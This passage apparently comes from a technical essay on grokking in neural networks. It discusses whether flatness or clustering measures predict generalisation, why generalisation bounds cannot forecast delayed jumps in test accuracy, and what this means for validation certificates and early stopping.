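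The clustering measure began to improve while the network was still memorising, before test accuracy rose, and then improved sharply as the network generalised. Relative flatness, by contrast, stayed poor throughout memorisation and improved only at about the time generalisation began.

Clustering appeared early but turned out not to be necessary for generalisation. When Han and colleagues trained an image network with a penalty that prevented clustering, it generalised as well as it did without the penalty. However, a penalty that pushed networks away from flat solutions worsened generalisation. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed around 60% under this penalty but reached about 78% after they removed it at epoch 200. The flatness measure fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training.

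They conclude that flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because a network that is 60% accurate on ten classes has still generalised considerably. The penalty also conflicts with cross-entropy, as they acknowledge, so part of the damage may come from disrupted training. Their theorem also shows that, once the classes have collapsed, relative flatness improves exponentially as the final layer's weights grow. A solution can therefore look flatter because the network has become more confident, even if it predicts the same classes.

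### Why a certificate cannot be a forecast

The measures that enter bounds are unlikely to give reliable early warning of an improvement in test error. A valid bound on the current model's test error is at least as high as that error, except with the small probability δ that the guarantee fails. During a plateau with near-zero test accuracy, the bound must therefore stay high however much the features have improved. Tightening the bound only brings it closer to the current error.

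The complexity term might still fall early, lowering a bound on test error from 300% to 120%, for example. Someone could use that fall as a measure of progress, but the bound would give no reason to expect test error to fall later, because it applies only to the current model.

Forecasting requires a theory of how the model will change. The exact equations for linear RFMs and Musat's two-weight model both give forecasts because they specify the data, the true rule and the training method. No comparable equations seem to exist for the quadratic or Gaussian RFM on modular arithmetic. Mallinar and colleagues' complaint is therefore well supported if it means that theory cannot predict the jump, but too strong if it means that no existing bound can distinguish a good zero-loss solution from a bad one.

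### Validation data and early stopping

Held-out examples provide a simpler certificate than any of these bounds. If nobody has used them in training or in choosing the model, they are a fresh sample, and the model counts as fixed in advance. The complexity C is then zero. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each side, 1,000 examples determine the error rate to within

√(log(40) / 2,000) = 0.043,

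or 4.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The calculation does not depend on the training loss, the number of weights or the source of the features.

The same examples can also be used to test many checkpoints. If training never used the examples, a guarantee that covers 1,000 checkpoints at once widens the margin of error only from 4.3 to 7.3 points. But each estimate describes a model that already exists. In modular addition, one can find a model's current error exactly by testing it on every remaining pair in the table. At iteration eight of the RFM run, knowing this error would still not have helped to predict the jump that followed. As Mallinar and colleagues point out, the validation loss at one iteration may be a poor guide to the validation loss a few iterations later.

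This undermines the usual reason for early stopping, which ends training when validation loss has not improved for a set number of checks. Stopping the RFM after five iterations without improvement would have left its accuracy near zero. In the division experiment by Power and colleagues, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss so far would have returned a model from near the start of training, because test loss rose for most of the delay. No fixed limit is safe in general, since the delay in grokking can grow in inverse proportion to the learning rate and the weight decay.

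Training for longer is not always worthwhile either. The RFMs trained on symmetric data never generalised to the held-out pairs, and some networks trained with Muon lost accuracy after they had grokked. Saving the best checkpoint protects against such drops in accuracy, so the main drawback of continuing is the computing time. Whether that time is worth spending depends on how often similar runs have improved late. In Lin and Wang's experiments, for example, most networks never generalised well. A flat validation curve can justify stopping to save computing time, but it is not evidence that the model has finished learning.
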